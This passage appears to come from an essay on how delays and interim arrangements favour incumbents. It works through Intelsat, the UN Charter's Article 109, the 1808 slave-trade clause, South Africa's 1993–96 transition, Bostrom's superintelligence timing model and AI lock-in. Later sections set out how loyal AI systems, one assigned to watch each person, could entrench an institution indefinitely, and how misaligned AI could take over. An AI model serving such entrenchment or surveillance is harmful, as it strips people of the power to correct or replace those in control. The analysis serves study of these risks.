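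Pressure to review the UN Charter has grown recently. In 2024, Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a review conference, and Japan's prime minister told the Assembly in September 2026 that members should carry out a review. A campaign described in Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* hopes for an Assembly vote in 2027 and a conference in 2030. Ryan supports a conference, though he admits that no procedure can remove the permanent members' veto over ratification. He thinks it could embarrass those members and produce political commitments that need no ratification, such as taking seriously the existing rule that a country should sometimes abstain from voting on its own disputes.

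Postponement may not have caused the permanent members' advantage. They would presumably have had the veto in 1945 even without Article 109, because the Soviet Union would not join on other terms. But if Dulles was right, the promise of a review led countries that would have rejected a permanent veto to accept one that looked provisional, and the permanent members lost nothing by breaking that promise.

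### The slave trade before 1808

At the American Constitutional Convention in 1787, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said that their states would not join a union that could ban the slave trade. The convention agreed to put off any federal ban for twenty years. Until 1808, Article I barred Congress from prohibiting the importation of people whom any existing state chose to admit, and Article V barred amendments to that clause. Individual states could close their own ports to the trade, and most did.

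The clause protected the slave trade from a congressional ban until 1808, but did not require the trade to end then. After that, Congress could decide by an ordinary majority. A law of 2 March 1807 banned imports of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the clause allowed.

Statista's yearly estimates of how many captives were shipped from Africa to mainland North America during the interval show how much the delay benefited those who used it.

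| Year | Captives |
|---|---|
| 1790 | 366 |
| 1795 | 2,061 |
| 1800 | 480 |
| 1803 | 2,317 |
| 1804 | 9,717 |
| 1805 | 10,917 |
| 1806 | 17,100 |
| 1807 | 28,892 |
| 1808 | 931 |

The yearly figures from 1789 to 1807 add up to about 86,600 people. About 80 per cent of them came in the last five years, and a third in 1807 alone. Other estimates for those five years are lower, but they also imply a rush at the end. *Slave Trade, African* gives more than 55,000 for the whole country, and the Equal Justice Initiative gives more than 40,000 for the port of Charleston.

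South Carolina reopened its ports to the slave trade at the end of 1803, and traders there expected a ban in 1808. ABC-CLIO describes planters who wanted more enslaved workers before Congress acted. The Louisiana Purchase and the spread of cotton also raised demand in those years, so the approaching ban doesn't fully explain the trade. Still, a known deadline gives those who hold power in the interim a strong reason to take as much as possible before it arrives, and the ban did not free the people already taken.

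The captives also added to their owners' political power, because the Constitution counted each enslaved person as three fifths of a free person in allotting House seats. If everyone who arrived from 1803 to 1807 had survived and lived in a state, they would have counted as about 41,000 people, more than the 35,000 needed for one seat after the 1810 census. The real effect was smaller, since many died and perhaps half were taken to areas that were not yet states. Still, people who gain from a delay can also gain votes on what happens next.

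The ban worked reasonably well at sea. By Statista's estimates, about 6,500 people were shipped from Africa from 1808 to 1820, less than a quarter of the number for 1807 alone. That total excludes people brought from elsewhere, however, and EBSCO notes that enforcement was weak and illegal imports persisted.

Slavery in the United States did not depend on imports. The number of enslaved people grew to nearly four million by 1860, mainly through births. Owners in Virginia and Maryland, who had more enslaved workers than they could profitably use, probably gained from the ban, because buyers further south could no longer import people from Africa. The exit rule worked almost perfectly for imports, but it left the question of slavery itself unresolved until the Civil War.

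### South Africa's interim constitution

The National Party had ruled South Africa since 1948 and built apartheid, the system of racial separation that denied most of the population the vote. In the early 1990s it negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, over how to replace that system. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write a new constitution. The National Party expected to lose the election badly, so it wanted to settle as much as possible beforehand.

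South Africa's negotiators compromised in 1993 on an interim constitution, which took effect with the first election open to all races, in April 1994. An elected assembly would write the permanent constitution, but it could not change 34 principles that the unelected negotiators had already agreed on, covering matters such as basic rights, independent courts and the powers of the provinces. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the final text complied with these principles.

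The interim constitution also made the winners share power. Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with at least 20 could claim seats in the cabinet. The ANC won 252 seats, and Nelson Mandela became president. The National Party won 82, just enough for its leader, F. W. de Klerk, to become a deputy president. The former ruling party was therefore a junior partner for most of the interim, while its main opponent led the government.

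The rule for ending the interim arrangement was much more exact than Intelsat's. The two houses of parliament, with 490 members in total, sat together as the constitutional assembly and had two years to produce a text. Passing it required two thirds of the members, or 327 votes. The ANC had 312, so it needed at least 15 votes from other parties.

However, the smaller parties had good reason to settle early rather than hold out, because each failure to agree would weaken their position. If the assembly failed to reach two thirds, a panel of experts would try to amend the draft. If that failed too, a simple majority could put a text to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent. The ANC had just won nearly 63 per cent of the national vote. If voters rejected the text, a new assembly would be elected, and it could adopt a constitution with 60 per cent instead of two thirds.

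The assembly adopted its text in May 1996, just before the deadline. In September the Constitutional Court refused to certify it. Among other faults, the judges found that the text gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had, which one of the 34 principles forbade. They also found that it did not protect the bill of rights well enough against later amendment. The assembly revised the text, the court approved it in December, and it came into force in February 1997.

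Compulsory power-sharing did not become permanent. One of the principles kept it in place until 1999, but the National Party, which had helped design the arrangement while in power, left the government in June 1996, partly because the new constitution would not guarantee it a place after 1999. The party won less than 7 per cent of the vote in the 1999 election and later dissolved.

White South Africans kept far more of their economic position. Both constitutions protected property, although the final one also provides for land reform and for returning land that people lost under racial laws after 1913. A 2017 government audit found that white people, less than a tenth of the population, owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals. The property clause is only one possible cause, since successive governments have also spent little on land reform and carried it out slowly. But a settlement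 that transfers offices quickly and property gradually, with compensation, is much easier on incumbents than one that transfers both quickly.

The two sides agreed because each could do the other great harm. The National Party controlled the army, the police and the civil service. The ANC could call millions of workers out on strike, and foreign governments had shown they would impose sanctions. Neither side could run the country for long without the other, at least until the election gave the ANC control of the state.

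### Dates, consent and dependence

| | Intelsat | UN Charter | Slave trade clause | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who began with the advantage | United States and Comsat | Five permanent members | States that wanted to import captives | National Party |
| Date | New treaty intended by 1970 | Vote on a conference in 1955 | Protection ended in 1808 | New text within two years |
| What happened without agreement | Interim rules continued | Veto continued | Trade stayed legal where states allowed it | Referendum, then a new election |
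| Whose consent the exit needed | The United States, in practice | All five permanent members | A majority in Congress | Two thirds of the assembly, or 60 per cent of voters |
| How far the holder needed others | For ground stations and customers | Not much | For buyers, but not for consent | For labour and an end to sanctions |
| Court that could reject the result | None | None | None with a set role | Constitutional Court |
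| Result | Vote capped at 40 per cent, management lost by 1979 | Veto unchanged | Trade banned at once, slavery continued | Share of government lost, much property kept |

All four arrangements had a date, so a date alone explains little about how they turned out. The Charter's date required members to vote on holding a conference, and they met this requirement by agreeing to hold one without setting a time. Intelsat missed its target by three years without any penalty. The other two dates were stronger because passing them had consequences. The slave traders automatically lost their protection in 1808, and in South Africa a missed deadline would have lowered the majority that the ANC needed.

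The clearest difference among these arrangements is whether ending them required the consent of those who held power under them. South Carolina could not stop Congress from banning the slave trade once the twenty years were over. The National Party could delay a new constitution but could not prevent one. By contrast, each permanent member of the Security Council can block any change to the veto on its own. None has had to yet, because no proposal to remove the veto has got far enough to need blocking.

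Intelsat does not fit this division, since the United States could probably have kept the interim rules in force by rejecting every alternative. It gave way because it wanted other countries to take part, and breaking its promise would have made it a less attractive partner. The permanent members depend much less on the goodwill of the countries asking them to give up the veto. Among these four cases, the holder kept its whole advantage only where the change required its consent and it could manage well enough without those asking for the change.

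An outside option, something worthwhile a party can do if it walks away, helped whichever side had one. South Carolina and Georgia won their twenty years because they could stay out of the union. The ANC could return to strikes and sanctions. But an outside option was not essential for the Europeans, who obtained better terms with hardly any alternative to Intelsat. An outside option is most useful when parties are agreeing to an interim arrangement, because they can still refuse to join.

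The Constitutional Court is the only court in the table that had a decisive role. It made sure that the interim led to a constitution that followed the agreed rules, some of which existed because the National Party had asked for them. A court can enforce a bargain against an unwilling interim holder, but it will enforce the parts that favour incumbents just as strictly.

The four cases were chosen because they are well documented and differ from one another, so they cannot show how often interim holders give up power. The table also has more features than cases, so almost any pattern in it could be a coincidence. The cases do show that interim holders sometimes lose their advantage, and that a promise to reconsider is not enough by itself to remove it.

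None of the holders had a technology that could have freed them from depending on others. The American satellites needed foreign ground stations, and the National Party needed miners, factory workers and soldiers who would obey. The permanent members came closest, because they included the strongest military powers and all five eventually had nuclear weapons. They also conceded least. Obedient AI systems could make a company or government more independent than any of these holders.

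## Does deciding now favour incumbents less?

Waiting can favour incumbents and still be the best option for everyone else, if the alternatives favour incumbents even more. Suppose the question is who may own the resources of other solar systems. The few governments and companies with the best rockets could settle it this year by claiming everything they can reach. Nearly every country could instead sign a treaty this year that gives each living person a share. Or everyone could agree to claim nothing until people understand more.

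| | Incumbents decide now | A broad bargain decides now | Everyone waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The few who can act alone | Everyone with enough influence to get a seat | Interim holders at first, then people nobody can yet name |
| How final it is | As final as they can make it | As final as the parties agree, perhaps with reviews | Open, although some options may close |
| Who pays | Everyone left out, perhaps for ever | Those without a seat, and incumbents who give something up | People who need a change soon |

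The claim and the treaty both count as deciding now, but they would leave incumbents in very different positions. Waiting will probably seem to protect incumbents when compared with the treaty, but it may seem the best protection outsiders can get when compared with the claim.

### If the same people would decide today

An incumbent strong enough to control what happens during a delay is usually strong enough to dominate a decision made today. In the estate example, if the legislature would reject the tenants' bill today, delay favours the tenants because it gives them time to find old deeds, win over the public and elect different legislators.

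Leaving a question open also gives challengers something to campaign for. People can petition a council to change its plans for the galaxy, but only until its fleet is too far away to recall. Incumbents who expect to lose ground therefore have a reason to decide early, as South Africa's National Party had before the first open election.

A small group deciding now might also take risks that most people would refuse. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival would rationally accept even bigger risks. An elderly ruler who hopes AI will let him live for centuries may not have time to wait for a safer system.

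These arguments support waiting only when incumbents would control the decision. If the tenants already have the votes, postponement takes away something they were about to win. One clue to which side would win is who asks for the delay, since an owner who expected to win would normally want the vote today. But he might also ask for a delay because he sincerely wants more evidence, or because he enjoys the rent too much to risk even a small chance of losing.

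### King's reply to those who told him to wait

In April 1963, Martin Luther King was in jail in Birmingham, Alabama, for campaigning against racial segregation. Eight local clergymen had called his activities "unwise and untimely". In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) replied that he had yet to join a campaign that seemed well timed to people who had not suffered from segregation. He wrote that he had heard "Wait!" for years, and that it "has almost always meant 'Never.'"

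King was especially disappointed by white moderates, who thought they could set the timetable for another man's freedom and kept advising black people to wait for a "more convenient season". A white Texan had written to him that black people would get equal rights eventually but might be in too much of a hurry. King called this a myth about time. He answered that time is neutral and that people of ill will had used it much more effectively than people of good will, so on his account a delay favours whoever uses it best.

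But King was willing to wait when he had a good reason. *Letter from Birmingham Jail* explains that his campaigners postponed their protests until after the city's mayoral election in March. When Eugene "Bull" Connor, the hardline commissioner of public safety, reached the run-off, they postponed again until the day after it, so that nobody could use the protests to cloud the issues. The people who suffered from this delay had chosen it themselves, for a stated purpose and until a particular day, whereas waiting for "a more convenient season" has no set end and lets someone else decide when the time has come.

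King also knew that segregation was wrong, and more study would not have changed that. A defender of the long reflection can reply that population ethics is different because nobody yet knows the right answer. This is a good reply as long as the wait covers only questions that are still unresolved. Ord would postpone only radical steps, which leaves people free to correct known injustices in the meantime. But whoever holds power during the wait could easily describe one of those injustices as a deep question that humanity has not yet settled.

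### People who would die waiting

Some people will die before a wait ends, even if they agree with its purpose. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. He argues that a well-controlled superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

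He counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, they will die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives 42 years on average, so launching immediately raises life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone is nearly 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on how far medicine would extend life. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent for an immediate launch to raise life expectancy.

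Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let p be the risk of catastrophe if people launched today, and r the rate at which research reduces that risk. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

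Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a year of research removes about 2 percentage points. That year, 2.5 per cent of people die, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of research removes about 5 points, while deaths that year lose only 1.25, so the best wait is over nine years. In both cases, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

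The table shows the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for this rate of research, as Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People also discount the future by 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
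| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year is also worth less than the last | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Waits of a century or more appear only when the risk is high and research is extremely slow. Bostrom also expects research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In that version, the best plan is usually what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

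### Who pays for the delay

The best launch date varies widely around the average, depending on how long a person has left to live. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Putting other life expectancies into Bostrom's formula, we find that someone with 8 years left should want to launch at once, someone with 20 years left should want to wait about four years, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly thirteen. If the young and healthy set the date to suit themselves, they will gain safety from a delay that some other people won't survive.

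Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average. Policymakers who give extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice recommend, will usually find that the best wait is shorter. Giving that extra weight would lengthen the best wait for someone who thinks dying before seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people value old age less only when it brings illness and loneliness.

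Bostrom also describes how a wait might never end. If the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. By the time the date arrives, a new group will have taken their place, with its own reasons for delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion, which are also the most likely to enforce a long reflection.

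But Bostrom's model assumes that a successful launch benefits everyone. Suppose a poor person has only a 10 per cent chance of getting the new medicine and otherwise keeps her 40 years. After a successful launch she would live another 176 years on average, and the highest risk at which launching improves her life expectancy falls from 97 to 77 per cent. If her chance of access is 1 per cent, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. Bostrom leaves such questions outside the paper, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. Launching early could therefore hurt the poor, as could launching late, depending on who controls the technology.

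The case for an early launch is also weaker if ordinary medicine improves. When Bostrom assumes that death rates fall to the same low level before launch, some of the best waiting times lengthen to several decades. He discusses this possibility but does not estimate how likely it is.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most people alive, so Bostrom's model gives him a stronger selfish reason than most to want an early launch, but he is more afraid that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom accepts that people may disagree about the risks and may care about their grandchildren as well as themselves. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

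### Animals and future people

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this paper. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even very long delays could be best for them if the delays made extinction less likely. Suppose that waiting a century would reduce the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent. The chance that later generations exist would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, but at the death rate in Bostrom's model, only about 8 per cent of people alive today would survive the wait. A delay can therefore harm people alive today, including the poorest, while benefiting people who do not exist yet.

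Animals are in a different position because they are already suffering. Farmers kill tens of billions of land animals a year, and this would presumably continue while people debated whether it was wrong. But people who decided now might take factory farming into space, which would be far worse than another century of it on Earth. Waiting is better for animals only if it makes the eventual decision-makers considerably more likely to consider their interests, much as outsiders needed a high enough r in the earlier example.

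A broad bargain might do little for animals or future people. People get concessions in a negotiation by offering or withholding something, which a hen and someone born three hundred years from now cannot do. Both could be represented only by trustees, whom the other parties would have to choose and could later ignore. So a treaty that looks generous to every living person could still divide the future among those who were alive and able to speak when the parties signed it.

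### How incumbents have lost ground

Delay helps challengers only if incumbents are likely to weaken in the meantime, as they usually have in the past. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes four reasons why governments have not lasted, and explains why each might matter less once AI can do everything people can do, at least as cheaply.

| What weakened incumbents | Example | What advanced AI could change |
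|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A dominant power could spot and stop rivals early |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed policy in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems do not age |
| New technology and opinions | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant group would no longer depend on people's support |
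| Coups and revolts | Soldiers join a rebellion or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

The evidence is mixed on how much death limits incumbents' hold on power. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because rivals and rebels seem to remove most dictators before old age does.

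### How AI could stop the erosion

*AGI and Lock-in* sets out how a government or other institution could keep its aims for millions of years. It would need to do four things:

1. Record the aims in detail. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its authors would have thought about new cases. An AI system, or perhaps a digital copy of a human mind, could answer questions about them.
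2. Protect the record. The institution would keep copies in many places and correct any copy that differed from the others. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, a majority of three will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent.
3. Give the work to loyal AI systems. They would need to learn about the world, which might gradually change their aims, so the institution would often reset them to a tested state. In hard cases, it could start up fresh copies of the original system and ask them to judge.
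4. Stop anyone from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. The institution could assign an AI system to watch each person.

The last step could become much cheaper. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour, or 88,000 dollars a year for each person watched. If the price fell tenfold every decade, which is within the historical range, the yearly cost per person would be under 900 dollars after twenty years.

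These steps protect an institution only if it already has uncontested military and economic power. They also require someone to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue their designers' intended aims. If nobody does, Finnveden and his co-authors think misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge, and today's incumbents would lose everything along with everyone else.

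Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such stability is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would choose it. They think it more likely than not that an institution could remove any internal source of change it wanted to, but they are less sure of this than of their arguments about storing information and defeating rivals. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the blog's own earlier version of the lock-in claim "pretty hand-wavy". Hanson's observation that firms and nations drift over time is a reasonable objection, but it concerns organisations made of people, who age, quarrel and cannot be reset.

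An institution could do all this in stages, first making itself secure for a few decades and then using that time to become secure for a few centuries. It could also delay choosing what to preserve. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if all of humanity took part, this process might look like the long reflection, but that a smaller group could follow the same path. Outsiders might find it hard to tell for a long time which of the two was happening.

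### A delay before such systems and a delay after

Suppose that incumbents who decide alone keep 90 per cent of future resources and leave 10 per cent to outsiders. If they lose power before deciding, whoever replaces them divides everything equally. Each year they have a 3 per cent chance of losing power, but loyal AI systems would cut this to 0.1 per cent. These invented figures illustrate how much the timing can matter over a 25-year wait.

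| When incumbents get loyal AI systems | Chance they still hold power after 25 years | Outsiders' average share |
|---|---|---|
| Not during the wait | 47% | 31 |
| After 10 years | 73% | 21 |
| Before the wait begins | 98% | 11 |

If incumbents decided today, outsiders would get 10 units. Suppose outsiders also lose 5 units by waiting, because some of them stay poor or die. If incumbents had no such systems, outsiders would still expect 26 units from waiting, so they would do much better to wait. If incumbents already had the systems, outsiders would expect only 6 units from waiting and would do better if incumbents decided at once.

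A pause on AI development could therefore help challengers by keeping these systems out of incumbents' hands while age, rivals and public opinion weaken their position. A pause that begins after AGI exists would have nearly the opposite effect if one group controlled the AGI. This conflicts with Bostrom's advice, because he thinks a pause improves safety most just after AGI arrives. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use some of its lead to work on safety, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. Ending then also limits the danger to outsiders, as long as the leader doesn't use its AGI to stop the competitor.

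The example assumes that new rulers would be more generous than the old ones, which is often untrue. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that society would have more time to prepare if advanced AI arrived later, but expects that authoritarian countries would then control more of the future. If the new rulers also kept 90 units, outsiders would gain nothing from the change and would still be worse off for having waited.

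On the same figures, incumbents have no selfish reason to accept less than 90 in a broad bargain if they can decide alone whenever talks fail. But if failed talks mean that everyone must wait 25 years without loyal AI systems, incumbents can expect only about 69. They might then settle for 70 today, which leaves 30 for outsiders and spares incumbents the drawbacks of waiting. So outsiders may get a better deal now if they can credibly threaten to make everyone wait.

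Once incumbents have loyal AI systems, they can expect 89 from waiting, and the threat is almost worthless. This supports the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. The reason to hurry differs from the one in Moorhouse's early deals, where both sides gained from not knowing who would win. Here incumbents may know that they are ahead, but they still need something from everyone else.

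### When each course favours incumbents most

Incumbents gain most from deciding alone when they are most powerful and nobody can reverse the result. A country that expects to lose its lead in AI within two years has a strong reason to decide who owns space this year. If a later government could easily repeal the decision, the country would gain much less, and challengers might even prefer to lose now and try again.

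A broad bargain favours incumbents most when they choose who takes part and can ignore the result if they dislike it. Weaker parties may then sign a bad agreement because the alternative is worse, and their signatures will make it look fair. Advanced AI makes the terms more important, because AI systems built to enforce a deal would enforce an unfair division just as effectively as a fair one.

Waiting favours incumbents most when they already have AI systems that can replace their human supporters, when the delay mostly harms other people, and when it cannot end without the incumbents' consent. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies to the armed forces, reducing public oversight and increasing the risk of a coup. Waiting favours incumbents least before anyone has AI systems that can replace human supporters, and when the people harmed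 by the delay can end it themselves, as King's campaigners could on the day after the run-off.
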